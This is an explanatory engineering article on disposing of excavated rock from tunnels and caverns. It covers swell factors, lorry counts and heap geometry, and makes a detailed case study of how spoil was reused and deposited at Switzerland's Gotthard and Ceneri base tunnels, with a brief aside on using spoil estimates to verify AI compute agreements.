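# Disposal of excavated rock from large tunnels and caverns

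## How much room and how much traffic a cubic metre of excavated rock needs

Spoil, which tunnellers also call muck, is the rock and soil dug out of a tunnel, shaft or cavern. Railways, roads, hydroelectric stations, storage caverns and military bunkers all produce it. Somebody has to haul it from the digging face, bring it out through a shaft or a portal (the surface entrance of a tunnel), and find a use for it or a place to leave it. The amounts can be very large. Two parallel 20-kilometre tunnels on the Follo Line, a railway south of Oslo, supplied 9 million tonnes of broken gneiss for a single fill that is to carry a new city district (Langford, Baardvik and colleagues, *TBM-kaks*, 2020).

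Disposal is mostly a problem of room and traffic. Broken rock takes up more space than solid rock, so the heap is larger than the hole it came from. It is also heavy, and moving it can occupy a road or a railway for years. Engineers planning a tunnel therefore need to calculate early on how many cubic metres the broken rock will fill once it is outside and how many loads it will take to get it there.

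The same calculation also works in reverse, so someone who can measure a heap or count lorries can estimate the size of a hole without entering it. Analysts watch the spoil at suspected nuclear sites for this reason. The method might also help verify agreements on artificial intelligence. A large AI data centre could in principle sit in a cavern, and if governments agree to limit such computing, as proposals for verifying AI agreements suppose, inspectors will want to know whether anybody has dug a hall for an undeclared one. The rock from that hall would have to be put somewhere, and its mass can be calculated from the hall's size.

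### One rock, three volumes

The same rock can be measured by three different volumes. The in-place volume is its volume before excavation, which equals the volume of the void left behind. The loose volume is the space it takes up after it has been broken and tipped, including the air between the pieces. The compacted volume is the space it takes up after machines have spread it in layers and rolled it. The mass stays the same, apart from any water the rock gains or loses.

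The growth from in-place to loose volume is called swell, or bulking. It happens because broken pieces do not fit back together as they did in the ground, which leaves gaps between them, according to the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling. The minerals themselves do not expand. The swell factor is the loose volume divided by the in-place volume.

If solid rock has almost no pores and a share *n* of a heap is air, each cubic metre of heap contains 1 − *n* cubic metres of rock, so the swell factor is 1 ÷ (1 − *n*). A heap that is one-third air has a swell factor of 1.5, and one that is 42 per cent air has a swell factor of 1.72.

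Rolling drives out only some of the air. In the conversion table in *Earthmoving Operations* (2025), a U.S. Army and Marine Corps manual for military engineers, one cubic metre of rock in the ground becomes 1.50 m³ after blasting and 1.30 m³ after compaction. By the formula above, even well-rolled rock fill is nearly a quarter air. In the same table, one cubic metre of ordinary loam expands to 1.25 m³ when dug but compacts to 0.90 m³, less than it filled in the ground, because natural soil already contains pores and the roller closes some of them. A contractor who builds an embankment the same size as the cutting therefore runs short of loam but has rock left over.

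Official tables list such factors rock by rock. Cetin, Bulduk and colleagues (2023), in *Weight-Volume Relationships and Conversion Factors for Soils and Aggregates of Wisconsin*, reprint the one that the US Federal Highway Administration issued in 2022. These are some of its rows, with the percentages turned into ratios:

| Material | Density in place (kg/m³) | Density loose (kg/m³) | Loose volume from 1 m³ in place | Compacted volume from 1 m³ in place |
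|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2,695 | 1,565 | 1.72 | 1.43 |
| Limestone | 2,600 | 1,595 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| Shale | 2,640 | 1,470 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Loam, dry | 1,795 | 1,230 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| Topsoil | 1,440 | 960 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

The densities and the factors should agree because the mass does not change, and for the three rocks they do. For topsoil, 1,440 divided by 960 is 1.50, but the table has 1.56. The error is small, but it suggests that these numbers may not have been checked closely.

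### How far to trust a swell factor

Handbooks give noticeably different bulking factors for the same rock. AusIMM's *Bulking Factors for Expansion of Common Rock Materials*, a table from the Australasian mining institute, lists 1.75 for both granite and limestone. The Army manual uses 1.50 for blasted rock of any kind in one table and 1.65 for shale in another. That shale figure falls between the 1.79 above and the 1.50 in Church's 1981 handbook. The British Geological Survey's *Bulking of soils & rocks classification descriptions* (Entwisle, Lee and Lawley, 2015) collects published values, which range from 1.50 to 1.86 for granite.

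Agreement between the tables is weaker evidence than it appears. *Portsmouth Bypass Phase 1 Earthwork Factors* (Voegele, 2008), a memo for an Ohio highway project, includes the 1988 version of the Federal Highway Administration's table. Its swell figures for granite, limestone, shale and topsoil match those in the 2022 edition, and a footnote credits them to the November 1958 issue of a magazine, *Western Construction*. The current official figures for these materials are therefore at least 68 years old, and other handbooks that repeat them are not independent measurements. According to the footnote, the factors also vary by 33 per cent either way. If that means a third of the listed swell, granite's swell factor could be anywhere from about 1.5 to nearly 2.

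Working engineers seem to know this and use lower factors than the tables give. For the Ohio road, Voegele recommended a compacted factor of 1.10 for shale and 1.20 for thickly bedded sandstone and limestone, where the attached table gave 1.49 for shale and roughly 1.35 for the other two. Voegele cited successful use of such values on other large earthworks in similar geology. West Virginia's highway designers used even lower factors, 1.05 and 1.15. When Cetin and colleagues surveyed 26 state transport departments, fewer than half reported that their design factors consistently matched what they found after construction. The same team dug and tested soils across Wisconsin. The state's guide had led designers to expect clay to differ by 25 to 35 per cent between its natural and compacted states, but the measured difference ranged from minus 5 to plus 9 per cent.

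Density varies much less. The footnote in the 1988 table gives a variation of only 5 per cent either way for the weight of material in the ground, and most hard rocks fall between 2.6 and 3.0 tonnes per cubic metre. Tonnes are therefore the better unit for comparing a hole with what came out of it, whenever someone has weighed the rock. This comparison, called a mass balance, sets the tonnes dug out against the tonnes reused, sold and deposited.

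Outsiders usually have to work from volumes instead, and they can mistake an assumed swell factor for a measured one. *Mining volumetrics by satellite saves time and money*, a promotional article by the satellite-survey company PhotoSat, describes a test at the Peñasquito gold mine in Mexico. PhotoSat took stereo satellite photographs on 31 January and 27 February 2010, built an elevation map from each pair, and subtracted one map from the other. The pit had lost 5,542,400 m³ of unblasted rock. PhotoSat multiplied this volume by an assumed swell factor of 1.25 to get 6,928,100 m³ for the same rock after blasting.

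Outside the pit, PhotoSat measured the growth of the waste dumps, the ore stockpiles and the leach pad, where the mine dissolves metal out of heaped ore. Together they gained 6,091,000 m³, 1.10 times the volume lost from the pit. PhotoSat mentions one reason for the low ratio: some of the material was overburden, the ground above the ore, which swells less. Haul trucks may also have compacted the dumps, and any ore that went straight to the mill would be missing from the count. The published figures do not allow anyone to separate these effects.

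An analyst who had seen only the heaps and divided their 6,091,000 m³ by a handbook swell factor of 1.5 would have estimated the excavated volume at about 4.1 million m³, some 27 per cent too low. According to the company, the satellite survey was accurate to better than 30 centimetres in height, so most of that error would have come from the swell factor.

### What blasting and boring do to the rock

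The size and shape of the excavated rock depend on how the tunnel is dug. In drill and blast, crews drill holes into the tunnel face, load them with explosives and fire them, which leaves coarse, blocky rubble to dig out. A tunnel boring machine presses a rotating head fitted with steel discs against the whole face. Each disc crushes a thin strip of rock to powder as it rolls, and cracks spread sideways from the strips until a flat chip breaks off between two neighbouring discs. Bellopede, Brusco and colleagues (2011), in *Main Aspects of Tunnel Muck Recycling*, sort the machine's spoil into dust, splinters, chips and the occasional large block loosened along a natural joint.

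The spacing of the discs limits the size of the chips. In the Norwegian samples that Langford and colleagues compiled from eleven hydropower tunnels and the Follo Line, the largest grains were usually 7 to 8 centimetres across. Gravel made up 50 to 70 per cent of the material, and fines (grains under 0.06 millimetres) made up 5 to 18 per cent. They estimated that the bored spoil they tested contained about ten times as much fine material as blasted rock. Fukui, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *Particle Distribution of Cuttings in Tunnel Excavation*, compared fragments from blasting with cuttings from five kinds of machine, including three types of drill. On average, the tunnel boring machine's cuttings were the largest of the five but smaller than the blasted fragments.

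Sources disagree on whether bored rock swells more than blasted rock. Bellopede and colleagues give a swell factor of 1.7 for boring machines and 1.5 for explosives, and conclude that landfilling costs more after boring, but they report no test behind either figure. The British bulking classes suggest that blasted rock swells more. Entwisle and colleagues assign the highest bulking, above 65 per cent, to strong rock that comes out in blocks, and only 40 to 55 per cent to weaker rock that breaks into many sizes. Either result is physically possible, because small grains fill the gaps between large ones, while flat chips lie across one another and hold gaps open. Measurements from Swiss tunnels, reproduced by Bellopede and colleagues, show 37 to 42 per cent air in bored chips of gneiss, shale and limestone, against 26 per cent in river gravel. The figures for bored chips correspond to swell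 factors of roughly 1.6 to 1.7, which makes 1.7 plausible but does not confirm it, since the samples were probably sieved and raw spoil with its dust still in it would hold less air.

Dust helps the spoil pack tightly under a roller. At the Follo Line fill, crews laid the spoil in layers 0.7 metres thick and drove a 25-tonne vibrating roller over each layer six times. Langford and colleagues report a dry density of about 2.15 tonnes per cubic metre from a radioactive gauge and about 2.28 from test pits. If the gneiss weighed 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre in the ground, each cubic metre of tunnel became 1.18 to 1.26 m³ of fill, less than the 1.30 in the Army table for blasted rock. The dust also holds water, and wet spoil does not pack well, so the builders put roofs over the conveyor and the stockpile and laid no spoil while it rained.

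Blasting and boring also leave different chemical residues in the spoil. Blasted spoil can contain nitrogen compounds from undetonated explosive, oil, bits of plastic from detonators and their wiring, and alkaline residue from sprayed concrete. Langford and colleagues found no oil or nitrogen compounds in the analyses of bored spoil from two Norwegian tunnels. Someone who samples a heap may therefore be able to tell which method produced it and so narrow the choice of swell factor.

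### From cubic metres to lorries

Three formulas turn a hole into traffic:

- mass = in-place volume × density in place
- lorry loads = mass ÷ payload, unless the truck body fills first
- movements = loads × 2, because each lorry also has to come back empty

The condition in the second line matters for light material. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps give the example of a scraper, a machine that scoops up earth and carries it, which holds 25 cubic yards and may carry 50,000 pounds. Cinders fill the bowl long before they reach the weight limit. A full bowl of gravel at 3,000 pounds per cubic yard would weigh 75,000 pounds, so the operator has to stop at two-thirds full. When the material fills the body before reaching the weight limit, the number of loads is the loose volume divided by the volume of the body.

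This example uses a hypothetical underground space of 500,000 m³, equivalent to one hall 20 metres wide, 20 metres high and 1,250 metres long, or several shorter halls side by side. It assumes rock of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, a swell factor of 1.5, a compacted factor of 1.3, lorries that carry 25 tonnes, trains that carry 1,000 tonnes, and 500 working days of haulage.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
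|---|---|---|
| Mass | 500,000 m³ × 2.7 t/m³ | 1.35 million t |
| Loose volume | 500,000 m³ × 1.5 | 750,000 m³ |
| Compacted volume | 500,000 m³ × 1.3 | about 650,000 m³ |
| Lorry loads | 1.35 million t ÷ 25 t | 54,000 |
| Lorry movements | 54,000 × 2 | 108,000 |
| Movements per in-place m³ | 108,000 ÷ 500,000 | about 0.22 |
| Lorry loads per working day | 54,000 ÷ 500 | 108 |
| Train loads | 1.35 million t ÷ 1,000 t | 1,350 |

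A movement rate of 0.22 means that one lorry passes, full or empty, for every 4.5 cubic metres of tunnel or cavern excavated. At 108 loads a day, lorries make 216 movements. If the site works ten hours a day, a lorry goes through the gate slightly more than once every three minutes for about two years. Trains would need fewer than three departures a day. The total number of loads depends on the volume excavated, and the daily number also depends on how long the work takes. Spread over 1,000 working days, the same 54,000 loads come to 54 a day.

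None of the inputs is exact. Spoil at the Follo Line contained about 7 per cent water by weight, and if the rock in the example picked up as much, it would need nearly 58,000 loads. The size of the truck body can also affect the count. At a swell factor of 1.5, the loose rock weighs 1.8 tonnes per cubic metre, so a 25-tonne load takes up 13.9 m³ and just fits into a 14 m³ body. At 1.7, the same truck fills up before it reaches its weight limit, and the job takes about 60,700 loads. Such corrections run to 10 or 15 per cent, which is small compared with the spread in swell factors. A count of weighed loads is therefore a better guide to the size of a hole than a survey of a heap, provided the observer can count every load and knows they carried rock.

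Inside the tunnel, crews may move rock by small train, rubber-tyred vehicle, conveyor belt or pipeline, and Tunnels and Tunnelling describes the limits of each. Trains normally manage slopes of up to 3 per cent. Rubber-tyred vehicles climb 10 per cent routinely and 20 per cent if necessary, but they need more ventilation. Belts run continuously and suit boring machines, though one fault can stop the whole line. Pipelines carry fine spoil as a slurry, which needs a separation plant on the surface to remove the water. A belt can also continue from the portal to a nearby heap, which would keep the 108,000 lorry movements off public roads.

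### A tall heap or a wide layer

Loose rock tipped from one point forms a cone. If its sides stand at 37 degrees, its height is 0.754 times its radius, and its volume, one-third of the base area times the height, is 0.789 times the radius cubed. The 750,000 m³ in the example would therefore make a cone about 74 metres high with a radius of about 98 metres, and would cover roughly 3 hectares.

Spread and rolled, the same rock makes 650,000 m³ of fill. In a layer 3 metres thick it covers about 22 hectares, or some thirty football pitches. This is seven times the land needed for a conical hill, which would be as tall as a twenty-storey building. Most real deposits lie between the two. Few are true cones, because builders terrace the slopes and level the tops for vehicles. The Follo Line fill reached 30 metres at its highest. At the densities that Langford and colleagues measured, its 9 million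 tonnes come to about 4 million m³, so it must cover at least 13 hectares, and more if parts of it are thinner than 30 metres.

Doubling the rock in a cone makes it only 26 per cent taller and wider, because volume rises with the cube of the radius, whereas doubling the rock in a layer of fixed thickness doubles the ground it covers. A cone's growth is therefore fairly hard to see from its outline alone. Photographs from above are enough to track a spreading layer, but tracking a growing cone requires height measurements like those at Peñasquito.

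Estimating the volume of a hole from its heap means dividing the heap's volume by the swell factor. Suppose a survey finds a new heap of 750,000 m³, but outside observers don't know the type of rock or the digging method. With a factor somewhere between 1.3 and 1.8, the hole could be anything from about 420,000 to 580,000 m³. Compaction also changes the heap's volume. If machines rolled the whole heap and reduced its swell factor from 1.5 to 1.3, it would shrink by 100,000 m³ with no rock removed, and someone carelessly comparing two surveys would record that as rock taken away.

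### Where the rock can go

Builders dispose of spoil in a few ways, which they often combine. The simplest is a spoil heap, a free-standing pile usually placed near the tunnel portal because longer haulage costs more. Langford and colleagues report that Norway's hydropower companies mostly left surplus rock in heaps beside the works in the 1980s, when they bored tunnels in areas with little demand for stone.

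A valley fill puts the spoil into a natural valley and raises its floor. It holds a lot of rock for its area, and it changes the course of any water that runs through the valley.

Placement in water means tipping spoil into a lake, a fjord or the sea to make new land or cover the bed. In Bergen, contractors lowered 350,000 tonnes of bored spoil through a pipe from barges and laid it 45 centimetres thick over polluted sediment at a depth of 20 metres. The main worry is the fines, which cloud the water. In laboratory tests, Langford and colleagues found that fines stay suspended longer in fresh water than in salt, and that bored and blasted spoil clouded normal seawater about equally.

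Dispersal spreads the spoil thinly or over many places, so no single large heap forms. The mass and the number of loads stay the same, but surveyors no longer have one heap to measure.

The last option is to use the rock as aggregate, which is crushed and graded stone for concrete, roads and embankments. How much can be reused this way depends on the quality of the spoil. Bellopede and colleagues report that bored grains larger than 8 millimetres are generally too flat for good concrete without further treatment, while smaller ones usually have an acceptable shape. Rock that contains much mica, or minerals that react with cement, causes problems whatever its shape. In *Performance-based Re-use of Tunnel Muck as Granular Material for Subgrade and Sub-base*, Riviera, Bellopede and colleagues (2014) observe that builders normally class most tunnel spoil as low quality, send it to landfill or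 undemanding uses, and reuse only small quantities on the site it came from. They consider this wasteful. They tested spoil from seven Italian sites, some of it from unpromising geology, and judged all of it mechanically suitable for use under roads.

Even a builder who reuses all the suitable rock will have some left over, because a tunnel needs less rock than its excavation produces. Bellopede and colleagues consider a tunnel with a cross-section of 90 m² in fairly poor ground, where the thick lining needs 46 m³ of concrete per metre of length. On their figures, that concrete takes about 66 tonnes of sand and gravel. (The paper prints this as the need per kilometre, but its own numbers give it per metre.) Each metre of tunnel yields 243 tonnes of spoil if the ground weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, so the lining uses the equivalent of about 27 per cent of the spoil. A cavern in sound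 rock needs a thinner lining and uses a smaller share. Even at 27 per cent, the 500,000 m³ excavation would reuse only some 370,000 tonnes of its own rock, leaving nearly a million tonnes, or about 39,000 lorry loads, to place elsewhere.

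## The Gotthard Base Tunnel: rock turned into concrete and moved by rail and conveyor

The Gotthard Base Tunnel carries trains under the Swiss Alps between Erstfeld in the north and Bodio in the south, through two parallel tubes, each 57 kilometres long. AlpTransit Gotthard, the company that built it for the Swiss government, dug about 152 kilometres of passages, including cross-passages, shafts and access tunnels. About 22 per cent of the spoil went back underground as concrete, somewhat less than the 27 per cent calculated above for a thickly lined tunnel in fairly poor ground. Trains, conveyor belts and barges took the rest away. The project's detailed records are not always consistent.

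### The missing three million tonnes

The Swiss federal government, the Schweizerische Eidgenossenschaft (2015), puts the total at 28.2 million tonnes of rock. Tunnels and Tunnelling lists the amounts by the place where the rock came out:

| Exit | Spoil (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Bodio (south portal) | 11 |
| Erstfeld and Amsteg (north) | 8 |
| Sedrun (shafts in the middle) | 4 |
| Faido (side access) | 2 |
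| Sum | 25 |

The sum is 3.2 million tonnes short of the federal total, probably because the figures date from different stages of the work. Teuscher and Zbinden (2002), in *Die AlpTransit-Projekte am Lötschberg und am Gotthard*, forecast 24 million tonnes. AlpTransit Gotthard's key figures, *Projektkennzahlen Rohbau Gotthard-Basistunnel* (2009), give 25 million but date from a year before the first tube broke through. The federal figure came out after the digging had ended. The amounts by portal add up to the 2009 total, so they very likely date from that earlier stage.

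No source attributes the extra 3.2 million tonnes to a particular portal, but Bodio seems an unlikely origin for much of it. *QuAntuM* (Bazzi Pedrazzini, Lanfranchi and Neuenschwander, 2020), a study for the Swiss Federal Roads Office, uses site records to put the amount removed from Bodio between 2001 and 2011 at about 10 million tonnes, a million less than the magazine's figure. Some growth in quantities was normal on this project. According to *Materials management at the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2009), the planners had allowed generous margins from the start but still had to rework their plans and plants, partly because quantities changed within and between the sections.

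### Which cubic metre?

Tunnels and Tunnelling also gives the spoil's volume as 13.3 million m³. With a mass of 28.2 million tonnes, its density would be 2.1 tonnes per cubic metre. Solid gneiss and granite have a density of about 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, so 13.3 million m³ cannot be the rock's volume before excavation.

Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues explain that engineers at the Gotthard measured the rock as solid volume and multiplied by 2.7 to get tonnes. If the federal total was calculated the same way, dividing it by 2.7 gives an in-place volume of 10.4 million m³.

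The tunnel's dimensions support the lower total of 10.4 million m³. Machines bored 85.5 kilometres of the passages at diameters between 8.8 and 9.6 metres, according to AlpTransit Gotthard, a volume of roughly 5.9 million m³. Crews blasted the other 66.3 kilometres. These blasted passages would need an average cross-section of 69 m² to bring the total to 10.4 million m³, or 112 m² to bring it to 13.3 million. The main tubes in the blasted section at Sedrun measure 60 to 134 m², according to Implenia's *Sedrun tunnel, lot 360, AlpTransit, Gotthard Base Tunnel*. But the blasted passages also include cross-passages and access tunnels, many of them smaller than a railway tube, so an average of 69 m² is much more plausible.

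The figure of 13.3 million m³ probably comes from the 2002 forecast of 24 million tonnes. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, that is 8.9 million m³ of solid rock, and a swell factor of 1.5 makes it 13.3 million m³ of loose rock. No source confirms this derivation, but the comparisons with the Great Pyramid also suggest it. Teuscher and Zbinden compared their 24 million tonnes to five Great Pyramids, and the magazine uses the same five for 13.3 million m³. Swissinfo's *When a mountain becomes an island* uses six for 28 million tonnes. Anyone who quotes 28.2 million tonnes with 13.3 million m³ is therefore most likely combining a final weight with the loose volume from an old forecast.

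The mistake leads to wrong estimates of the tunnel's excavated volume. Taking 13.3 million m³ as the in-place volume gives an estimate that is 27 per cent too high. Treating it as the loose volume of all the spoil and dividing by 1.5 gives 8.9 million m³, which is 15 per cent too low.

Specialists' figures need the same check. Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues give about 1.7 million m³ and 4.7 million tonnes for four years of machine boring at Bodio, or 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre, which is reasonable after rounding. They give about 150,000 m³ and 510,000 tonnes for a blasted bypass tunnel and a short stretch of loose ground nearby. That is 3.4 tonnes per cubic metre, denser than any gneiss, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover something else. They also found that many of the site's files did not state clearly whether a volume was solid or loose, and that the method of measurement differed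 from deposit to deposit.

### Trains, belts and barges instead of lorries

Disposal was a sensitive point in the political decision to build the tunnel. The Alpine valleys are narrow, with little room even for local roads, and the approval called for as little disturbance to people and nature as possible. Charly Simmen, who managed disposal for AlpTransit, told Tunnels and Tunnelling that this left only rail, conveyors and boats. Moving the 28.2 million tonnes of rock by lorry, at 25 tonnes a load, would have taken 1.13 million loads, or 2.26 million movements counting both directions.

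AlpTransit also kept disposal out of the main tunnelling contracts. Adrian Wildbolz, who supervised the northern drives, argued that a firm hired only for disposal gives it the priority that a main contractor does not. Cédric Thalmann, a Swiss specialist in tunnel spoil, writes in *The use of TBM spoil* that few contractors offer to process rock as well as dig it, and that a client needs to start on a spoil plan at least two years ahead.

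The conveyors totalled about 70 kilometres. At Bodio, crews first drove a separate 3.16-kilometre tunnel, just big enough for a belt, through the hillside to an old extraction pit at Biasca in the next valley. In the north, AlpTransit laid temporary tracks beside the existing railway. Trains took rock from Erstfeld to a crushing plant at Amsteg and brought some of it back as aggregate, so no space was needed for a second plant.

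Handling the rock was more awkward at Sedrun, because the tunnel there lies at the bottom of shafts more than 800 metres deep. Rock came up the shafts to a surface plant that made it into aggregate. The aggregate then went back down to a concrete plant at the foot of the shafts (Hürlimann 2010, *Optimierung des Betonsystems der Alptransit-Baustelle Sedrun*).

An outside observer counting lorries in the Gotthard valleys would have missed nearly all the spoil, because conveyors and trains carried it. The observer could instead have counted trains or watched the pit at Biasca fill. The conveyors at the Ceneri Base Tunnel, the Gotthard's shorter neighbour to the south, were designed to carry 1,000 tonnes an hour, equal to 40 lorry loads.

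### From flat chips to concrete

In 1992 Swiss engineers did not believe that rock from boring machines could make high-quality tunnel concrete. They thought the spoil was too fine, the chips too flat and the mica content too high, and they expected sand made entirely by crushing to vary too much (Wyss 2024, in *Tunnelbau*). Flat, angular grains catch on one another, so the wet mix flows badly unless the plant adds water or cement, and extra water weakens the concrete. Mica, a mineral that splits into thin flakes, also makes fresh concrete harder to work.

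Thalmann took up the problem at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, in 1992 and completed a doctoral thesis on it in 1994, which Wyss calls pathbreaking. One change was in how engineers judged the rock. Thalmann regards the standard tests on loose grains as a useful first indication but considers it more important that the finished concrete meets its requirements. By that standard, rock that fails a rule written for river gravel may still be usable if engineers can design a mix that works. AlpTransit followed this approach and set up a permit system for concrete mixes, alongside continuous tests on the raw rock and the crushed grains. Hitz and Kruse (2016) report in *The mountain from the mountain* that the project needed new methods for processing the rock and designing the mixes, and that it saved a considerable amount of money.

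Thalmann describes tests carried out before excavation on drill cores and surface samples to determine the rock's strength, how it breaks, and which minerals are visible under a microscope. The client and the tunnel builder later graded the spoil as it came from the face. Class A was good enough for concrete, and class B went to fill and landscaping.

According to Tunnels and Tunnelling, the boring machines broke off pieces up to 400 millimetres long, far larger than the 70 to 80 millimetres typical of the Norwegian samples described earlier. The contracts required crews to crush everything to 150 millimetres before it left the tunnel. Outside, a specialist contractor ran the rock through a series of crushers to produce sizes from sand to large stones.

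The crushed pieces were still too angular. AlpTransit and the university in Zurich worked on this problem for four years and developed a machine they called the Hurricane, which tumbles stones through conical chambers until their sharp edges wear off. AlpTransit installed Hurricanes at Amsteg, Sedrun and Bodio.

Washing then removed the dust, and sieves separated the grains by size. A concrete plant needs the sizes separated because each mix uses fixed proportions of sand and stone, which a crusher rarely produces. Any grains of a given size beyond what the mixes require are surplus, even if the rock is sound.

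Mica caused problems in the south, where the rock is a mica-rich gneiss. Washing removes the mica in the dust but leaves the flakes in the sand. *Concrete casting in the construction of the Gotthard Base tunnel* describes Bodio and Faido as the first places where anyone used crushed mica sand on a large scale. The mica content was high and kept changing, and mixes that had passed tests before construction proved unreliable on site. Engineers had to run large experiments during tunnelling. They solved the problem mainly by using a different cement and better additives, and by asking for a more even supply of sand.

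Another test checked for alkali reaction, in which certain forms of silica in the rock react slowly with alkalis from cement to form a gel. The gel absorbs water and swells, which can crack concrete years after it has set. A tunnel lining has to last for generations, and discovering this fault late would be expensive. Thalmann lists the Swiss guideline for preventing the reaction among the checks on aggregate, along with tests for flat grains, crushing resistance and frost damage.

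Presses squeezed the dirty water from washing into a sludge with less than 30 per cent water. Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues found that sludge from machine-cut rock was fairly clean, with under 50 milligrams of hydrocarbons per kilogram of dry matter. Sludge from blasted rock contained 50 to 500 milligrams per kilogram, and more nitrite. Some sprayed concrete always bounces off the tunnel wall, and when crews let it fall in with the spoil, the sludge contained more chromium VI, a toxic form of chromium that comes from cement.

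### Where the rest of the rock went

According to Tunnels and Tunnelling, 22 per cent of the excavated rock returned to the tunnel as aggregate, and the project needed almost no quarried stone. Another 24 per cent went to disposal sites. More than half went by train to a separate contractor, who supplied it to outside users, and much of this was used to build embankments for road and rail projects around Zurich. The last 1 per cent was contaminated, mostly by oil, and went to landfill.

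AlpTransit Gotthard gives a higher figure, 9 million tonnes or 36 per cent, for class A rock. This is raw rock fit for processing, while the 22 per cent is aggregate that reached the tunnel. With the processing losses that Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues report, 9 million tonnes of raw rock would yield between 4.5 million tonnes of aggregate, if machines had cut all of it, and 6.9 million, if crews had blasted all of it. Twenty-two per cent of 25 million tonnes is 5.5 million, which falls within that range.

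The 22 per cent figure can also be checked against the amount of concrete. AlpTransit Gotthard lists 2.3 million m³, which takes about 4.1 million tonnes of aggregate at the usual 1.8 tonnes per cubic metre. The figure may therefore be somewhat high, though rebound and discarded concrete would account for part of the difference.

Other Swiss projects have used a larger share of their spoil in concrete. The builders of Linth-Limmern, a power station high in the Alps, needed aggregate for a dam and made a million tonnes of it from 1.7 million tonnes of spoil, according to Thalmann's figures.

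BAFU's *Verwertung von Aushub- und Ausbruchmaterial* (2021), guidance from the Swiss environment office, cites a legal duty to reuse clean excavated rock as completely as possible. Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues list refilling old pits and approved changes to the terrain among the legally recognised kinds of reuse. By that definition, nearly all the spoil can count as reused even if most of it is left in the landscape.

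The largest land deposit is the pit at Biasca, where builders took material for the Gotthard motorway in the 1980s. Smaller ones lie in the valley at Faido and in a side valley near Sedrun, where the fill forms a platform for future housing. If the disposal sites took 24 per cent of 25 million tonnes, they hold 6 million tonnes. Lake Uri holds 2.5 million of that, which leaves 3.5 million for all the deposits on land. The magazine also reports that much of the spoil from Bodio went to Biasca. This is consistent with the 24 per cent figure only if "much" means less than a third of Bodio's 11 million tonnes.

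*Storage sites for tunnel excavation material* (2018) describes the Chalchofen deposit at the Gotthard and the Sigirino deposit at the Ceneri. It explains that outside circumstances often help decide where a deposit is located and can lead to a less than ideal site. Engineers investigated the ground and measured its behaviour during filling, which allowed them to fit more rock into the space available and keep it stable.

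### Blasted rock at the Ceneri

The Ceneri Base Tunnel is 15.4 kilometres long and also has two tubes. AlpTransit used a boring machine only for an access tunnel and blasted the rest. Its records gave Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues something to set against the mostly machine-bored Gotthard. They report these amounts of waste, and the third row follows by subtraction:

| | Machine-cut rock | Blasted rock |
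|---|---|---|
| Washing sludge, share of rock entering the aggregate plant | 15% | 8% |
| Surplus material, share of rock entering the plant | 30–35% | 15–20% |
| Usable aggregate, share of rock entering the plant | 50–55% | 72–77% |
| Rebound, demolition debris and floor cleaning, share of all spoil | 2.0–2.5% | more than 2.5% |
| Sludge from treating tunnel water, share of all spoil | 0.5% | 0.3% |

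Making one tonne of aggregate takes 1.8 to 2 tonnes of bored rock but only 1.3 to 1.4 tonnes of blasted rock. Boring produces more dust, which ends up as sludge, and more grains in sizes that the concrete plant cannot use. However, the waste from boring is usually less polluted than the waste from blasting.

The water-treatment sludge is small in quantity but contaminated, with hydrocarbons well above 500 milligrams per kilogram. At 0.5 per cent of 25 million tonnes, it would come to 125,000 tonnes. AlpTransit Gotthard lists 0.1 million tonnes of sludge sent to landfill, so the two sources agree well. The washing sludge must have been much larger, perhaps a million tonnes, and the company must have counted it in another category.

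The excavation method's contribution to the difference in yield is harder to determine. Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues drew up 58 scenarios from the Gotthard data, each covering a chosen period and set of drives, and only two involved blasting alone. The comparison is therefore largely between two tunnels with different rock and different processing plants. The direction of the result is plausible because blasted rock starts out coarser, but the gap could differ for another pair of tunnels.

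The better yield did not lead to more reuse either. Tunnels and Tunnelling reports that only about 0.4 million tonnes of the Ceneri's aggregate came from its own spoil. Trains brought another 1.6 million from a quarry at Hüntwangen. The tunnel thus reused about 5 per cent of its rock as aggregate, compared with 22 per cent at the Gotthard. Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues write that the project's design, the geology and changes during construction determine how much rock becomes aggregate. They also note that designers almost never consider waste when they choose between boring and blasting. At the Ceneri, the choice depended on ground conditions and cost.

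Blasting breaks away some rock beyond the planned outline, which engineers call overbreak. It was below 1 per cent in the main machine drives at Bodio and 5 per cent in the blasted bypass tunnel there, but 14.1 and 16.5 per cent in two long periods at the Ceneri. The builders had expected 7.9 million tonnes of rock in total and excavated nearly 9 million, about 14 per cent more. Overbreak could explain most of the increase, unless the forecast already included it. An inspector comparing a declared design with the excavated rock should allow for a surplus of this size before suspecting an undeclared chamber.

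Nearly all the Ceneri rock went to a deposit at Sigirino, about 2 kilometres from the portal. About 30 kilometres of conveyor belts carried 99.9 per cent of the rock, and the main line ran to the deposit, which has room for 7.5 million tonnes. The builders excavated nearly 9 million tonnes and reused 0.4 million, so either they enlarged the deposit or about a million tonnes went elsewhere.

### What remains to be seen

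The Sigirino deposit is the easiest of these traces to recognise. Its 7.5 million tonnes of rock would fill about 3.4 million m³ at the densities measured at the Follo Line. The contractor shaped the rock into embankments, built roads on it and planted it. Vegetation will soften its appearance, but the ground will stay higher than it was before the tunnel.

Biasca is nearly the opposite case, because the fill restored the valley's earlier profile and is therefore hard to notice. Old aerial photographs or elevation maps would still show the pit, but a surveyor who compared the present surface only with the one before the motorway would find little change and could miss millions of tonnes of rock.

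The transport and processing sites are less durable evidence. AlpTransit intended the tracks between Erstfeld and Amsteg to be temporary, and crushers and silos can be dismantled and sold. The conveyor tunnel between Bodio and Biasca will probably last longer, since a tunnel is much harder to remove than a siding. The plants were publicly known while they ran, and Thalmann recommends them as attractions that help win over local residents.

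BAFU's guidance sets out a procedure for drawing up a tunnel's disposal plan, and the builders of the Gotthard published their totals while they were still digging. Bazzi Pedrazzini and colleagues assembled a database of 406 parameters for 4,928 days, from January 2001 to June 2014. The data needed a good deal of cleaning because staff had changed, laboratories and deposits used different systems, and many entries were impossible values that nobody had needed to correct on a site handling millions of tonnes.

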